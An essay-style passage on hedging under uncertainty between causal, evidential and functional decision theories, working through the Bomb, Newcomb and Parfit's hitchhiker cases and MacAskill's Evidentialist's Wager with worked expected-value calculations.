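In the Psychopath Button case, with the figures used earlier, CDT initially values pressing at +5 and EDT values it at −85, so an agent with more than about 5.6% credence in EDT should refrain. The agent can reach this answer without deliberating to an equilibrium. MacAskill imagines a button wired to the brain that works as soon as someone begins to intend to press it, and he still thinks pressing would be a mistake.

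The method weakens one argument for EDT, however. With the usual prizes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to EDT, while two-boxing is better by $1,000 according to CDT. A credence in EDT of just over 0.1% is therefore enough to justify one-boxing, so the intuition that one should one-box is poor evidence that EDT is true. When MacAskill, a former one-boxer, considered prizes of $10 and $20, he felt almost no inclination to one-box. He felt inclined to do so again only when the opaque box's prize was about twenty times the other.

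### Doubt about the theory or doubt about the boxes?

Schmidtz and Wright explain the switching differently. They think people doubt the claim that their choice can't affect the opaque box. If the box sits on a stage, someone can be heard moving around underneath, and the predictor also works as a magician, it would be foolish to bet $1 million on that claim. If the box is transparent, the doubt disappears and they would take both boxes.

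MacAskill replies that he would still one-box in the gum problem if the gum were replaced by a cure for 10,000 children. That doesn't rule out their explanation, because someone who follows CDT but thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the choice affects the box should also give up 10,000 lives for a chance to save a million.

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) report a study they ran in which people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. Both explanations predict this result. In any case, people's intuitions don't establish that they should hedge, so the paper offers two further arguments.

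In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box may hold $1 million. CDT is indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing, while EDT strongly favours one-boxing. Someone with 90% credence in CDT loses nothing by CDT's standards if they one-box, so it seems they should one-box.

The other argument concerns a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. It costs $5, and lives depend on your choice. Under CDT, buying the book and then two-boxing is worse than two-boxing straight away, and under EDT the same is true of one-boxing. So neither theory can justify buying the book, even though refusing to spend $5 would seem reckless.

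### Hedging in front of the bomb

Once the agent has seen the bomb, all three theories put the cost of Right at about $100. CDT and EDT put the cost of Left at $10 million, while FDT puts it at almost nothing. Let k be the agent's combined credence in CDT and EDT, with the rest in FDT. Left then has an expected cost of

k × $10,000,000

Left is therefore better only if k is below 1 in 100,000. An agent that is 99% sure of FDT should still take Right, because Left has an expected cost of $100,000.

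The same method gives very different answers in other cases. The figures below are for an agent that has already made its observation.

| Case | At stake under CDT and EDT | At stake under FDT | Credence in FDT needed to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | $9,999,900 | About $100 | Above 99.999% |
| Ransomware, if the gang errs 0.1% of the time | $49,000,000 | $949,000 | Above 98.1% |
| Two full transparent boxes | $1,000 | $979,010 | Above about 0.1% |
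| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | $1,000 | $9,799,010 | Above about 0.01% |

An agent with equal credence in FDT and its rivals would take Right and pay the driver, so hedging between theories is another way to justify both choices. But the same agent would leave the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem, where many people would take both boxes.

In Bomb, doubting FDT has the same effect as doubting the story (δ in the earlier calculation). But MacAskill can only stipulate that his story is true, not that the reader is certain of FDT. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.999% sure of a theory that so many philosophers reject.

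### Do the theories share a scale?

To compare the stakes, an agent must measure them on a common scale. This is a serious problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, because a theory based on duties and one based on consequences may value different things. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier to solve for decision theories. CDT and EDT use different probabilities, but neither determines how much a life or $100 is worth, so the agent can use its own values under both theories.

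This works well for CDT and EDT, but FDT and UDT raise a further problem because they score policies from before the observation. Suppose it rains one day in 1,000 and carrying an umbrella on a wet day is worth $10. On a wet day, the stakes are $10 under CDT but only 1 cent under UDT, which averages over all days, wet or dry. The two theories agree completely about umbrellas, and the smaller figure doesn't mean the choice is less important under UDT. To put both on the same scale, we should divide UDT's figure by the probability of the observation, 1 in 1,000.

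In Bomb, the probability of seeing a bomb depends on the agent's policy. An agent with a policy of taking Right is almost certain to see one, so dividing by that probability leaves FDT's stake at about $100. An agent with a policy of taking Left has only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of seeing one, so dividing raises the stake to $10²⁶, the total saved by the 10²⁴ agents that take an empty Left box for every agent that burns. With that stake, a credence in FDT of 1 in 10¹⁸ would be enough to justify taking Left.

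Neither theory specifies which probability to use, so the threshold of 1 in 100,000 depends on measuring FDT's stake as the average saving per agent. A defender of FDT could reject that choice. Rescaling matters less in the hitchhiker case, where it can only increase FDT's stake and so strengthen the case for paying.

### Stakes that favour a non-causal theory

CDT and EDT prevail in Bomb because, under both theories, a life is at stake. *The Evidentialist's Wager* describes a case in which the stakes favour EDT over CDT. One box contains a dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The other contains ten doses if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected you to take only that box. Under EDT, one-boxing saves an expected 9.9 lives and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing.

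Someone with only 1% credence in EDT should two-box, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. But the universe may contain many other people who reason similarly and face similar choices. Your one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too, and an altruist cares about the lives they save. This raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, because you don't cause anyone else's choice. One-boxing becomes the better choice once the stakes under EDT rise by a factor of 11.25. If your one-boxing makes each of the others just 1 percentage point more likely to one-box, 1,025 of them are enough. The paper cites an estimate that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

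MacAskill and colleagues conclude that altruists should usually follow EDT even if they think CDT is much more likely to be true. They say the same argument favours FDT over CDT. The argument assumes that agents who tend to choose as you do outnumber those who tend to do the opposite, which they consider reasonable unless you have some reason to think you are unusual.

One objection is that this comparison always favors the theory that counts the most people. Critics object similarly to weighing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, against average utilitarianism. If the two theories assign the same stakes in a world with one person, the stakes are a million times larger under the total view in a world of a million people, so the total view nearly always wins.

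Correlations can also reduce EDT's stakes. Suppose you can give $10,000 to a good charity by taking both boxes, or probably $20,000 by taking one. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and will make the same decision, but his donation will undo as much good as the same sum given to your charity would do. The stakes are still $10,000 under CDT, but they fall from $9,600 to $4,800 under EDT. EDT therefore doesn't automatically outweigh CDT, though according to the paper such cases are probably rare.

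The objection is harder to answer if the universe is infinite. One proposal is to compare the expected value of two acts within larger and larger regions around the agent. As the regions grow, the stakes increase without limit under EDT but stay the same under CDT, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for its recommendation to prevail. One difficulty is that the proposal's verdict can depend on where people are located, even when everyone's welfare is the same.

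The wager can also reverse the answer in Bomb. Suppose that N other people share the agent's decision function and have faced the same choice, and that the agent values their money and lives as much as its own. Under FDT, (N + 1) × $100 is now at stake. An agent with 99% credence in CDT and 1% in FDT should then take Left if N is above about 9.9 million.

Even EDT recommends Left if N is above about 100,000. The agent can see its own bomb but can't see into the other people's boxes. If it takes Left, that is evidence that they would too, and therefore that nearly all of them found Left empty and saved $100. MacAskill made the agent the last person in the universe, but that doesn't exclude people who lived earlier.

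### Hedging over acts or over policies

The predictor in Bomb can foresee that an agent will hedge between decision theories. She simulates the agent seeing a bomb, finds that it weighs the theories and takes Right, and puts a real bomb in Left. The agent then pays $100 to avoid a bomb that is there because she predicted it would hedge. An agent who hedges this way with 99% credence in FDT therefore does no better than one that is certain of CDT.

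The agent might instead hedge over policies, choosing a policy by weighing the theories' verdicts on it and then doing what the policy prescribes. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* draws a helpful distinction between judging acts directly by their consequences and judging them by whether they conform to the best rules. MacAskill's example of the second approach is rule-consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences.

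The result depends on when the agent chooses its policy. Assume the policy is binding and the agent is certain the story is true. Let p be the agent's probability, after the prediction but before looking, that Left contains a bomb.

| When the agent chooses | CDT favours | EDT favours | FDT favours | A hedging agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Left, by about $100 | Left, by about $100 | Left, by about $100 | Left, whatever its credences |
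| After the prediction, before looking | Right, by p × $9,999,900 | Left, by about $100 | Left, by about $100 | Usually Right |
| After seeing the bomb | Right, by $9,999,900 | Right, by $9,999,900 | Left, by about $100 | Right, unless k is below 1 in 100,000 |

Before the prediction, there is nothing to hedge, because even CDT recommends a binding policy of taking Left.

CDT treats the contents of the box as fixed once the prediction has been made. If the agent has 50% credence in CDT, it should choose a policy of taking Left only if p is below about 1 in 100,000. As with closed boxes, whether p is that low depends on which choice the agent already expects to make.

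If the policy isn't binding, an agent that weighs the theories again when it sees the bomb will switch to Right, and the predictor will foresee this. So hedging over policies gets the free box only if the agent is bound by its policy or accepts Follow-Through. An agent unsure about Follow-Through could hedge over that too. But the stakes are still $10 million against $100, so it would take Left only if it were about 99.999% sure that policies are the right thing to hedge over.

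### Uncertainty about how to hedge

An agent that doubts every decision theory should presumably also doubt the rule for weighing them. That rule has a causal version, which uses the agent's current credences, and an evidential version, which uses the credences the agent would have after learning what it had chosen.

MacAskill describes a case where they disagree. Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. One-boxing will save 2 million lives according to both theories. Two-boxing will save 1 million according to EDT and 3 million according to CDT. Sophie thinks that what ordinary people do in such cases is evidence about which theory is true, and she considers herself ordinary. If she two-boxes, her credence in CDT will rise to 60%.

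With her current credences, two-boxing is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million lives, so the causal version recommends one-boxing. With the credences she would have after two-boxing, it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million, so the evidential version recommends two-boxing. She can expect to save fewer lives if she follows the evidential version. MacAskill uses this to turn the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against evidential reasoning.

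Choosing between the two versions would require another rule, and the agent could doubt that rule too. MacAskill thinks this regress often stops because the competing rules usually agree. He also constructs a case in which the answer alternates between two acts from one level of the regress to the next, and says there is no fact about which act is more rational in that case. MacAskill and colleagues treat the regress as a major unsolved problem, partly because a reasonable person might give some credence to My Favourite Theory, the view that one should follow the theory one finds most likely.

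In Bomb, My Favourite Theory and hedging give conflicting recommendations to an agent with 60% credence in FDT and 40% in CDT and EDT together. My Favourite Theory follows FDT and recommends Left, which it rates about $100 better than Right. Hedging weighs the theories by credence and recommends Right, which it rates about $4 million better than Left. If the agent also weighs these two approaches by its credence in each, it should take Right unless its credence in hedging is below about 1 in 40,000. But a supporter of My Favourite Theory can reject this calculation because it already assumes that the agent should hedge.
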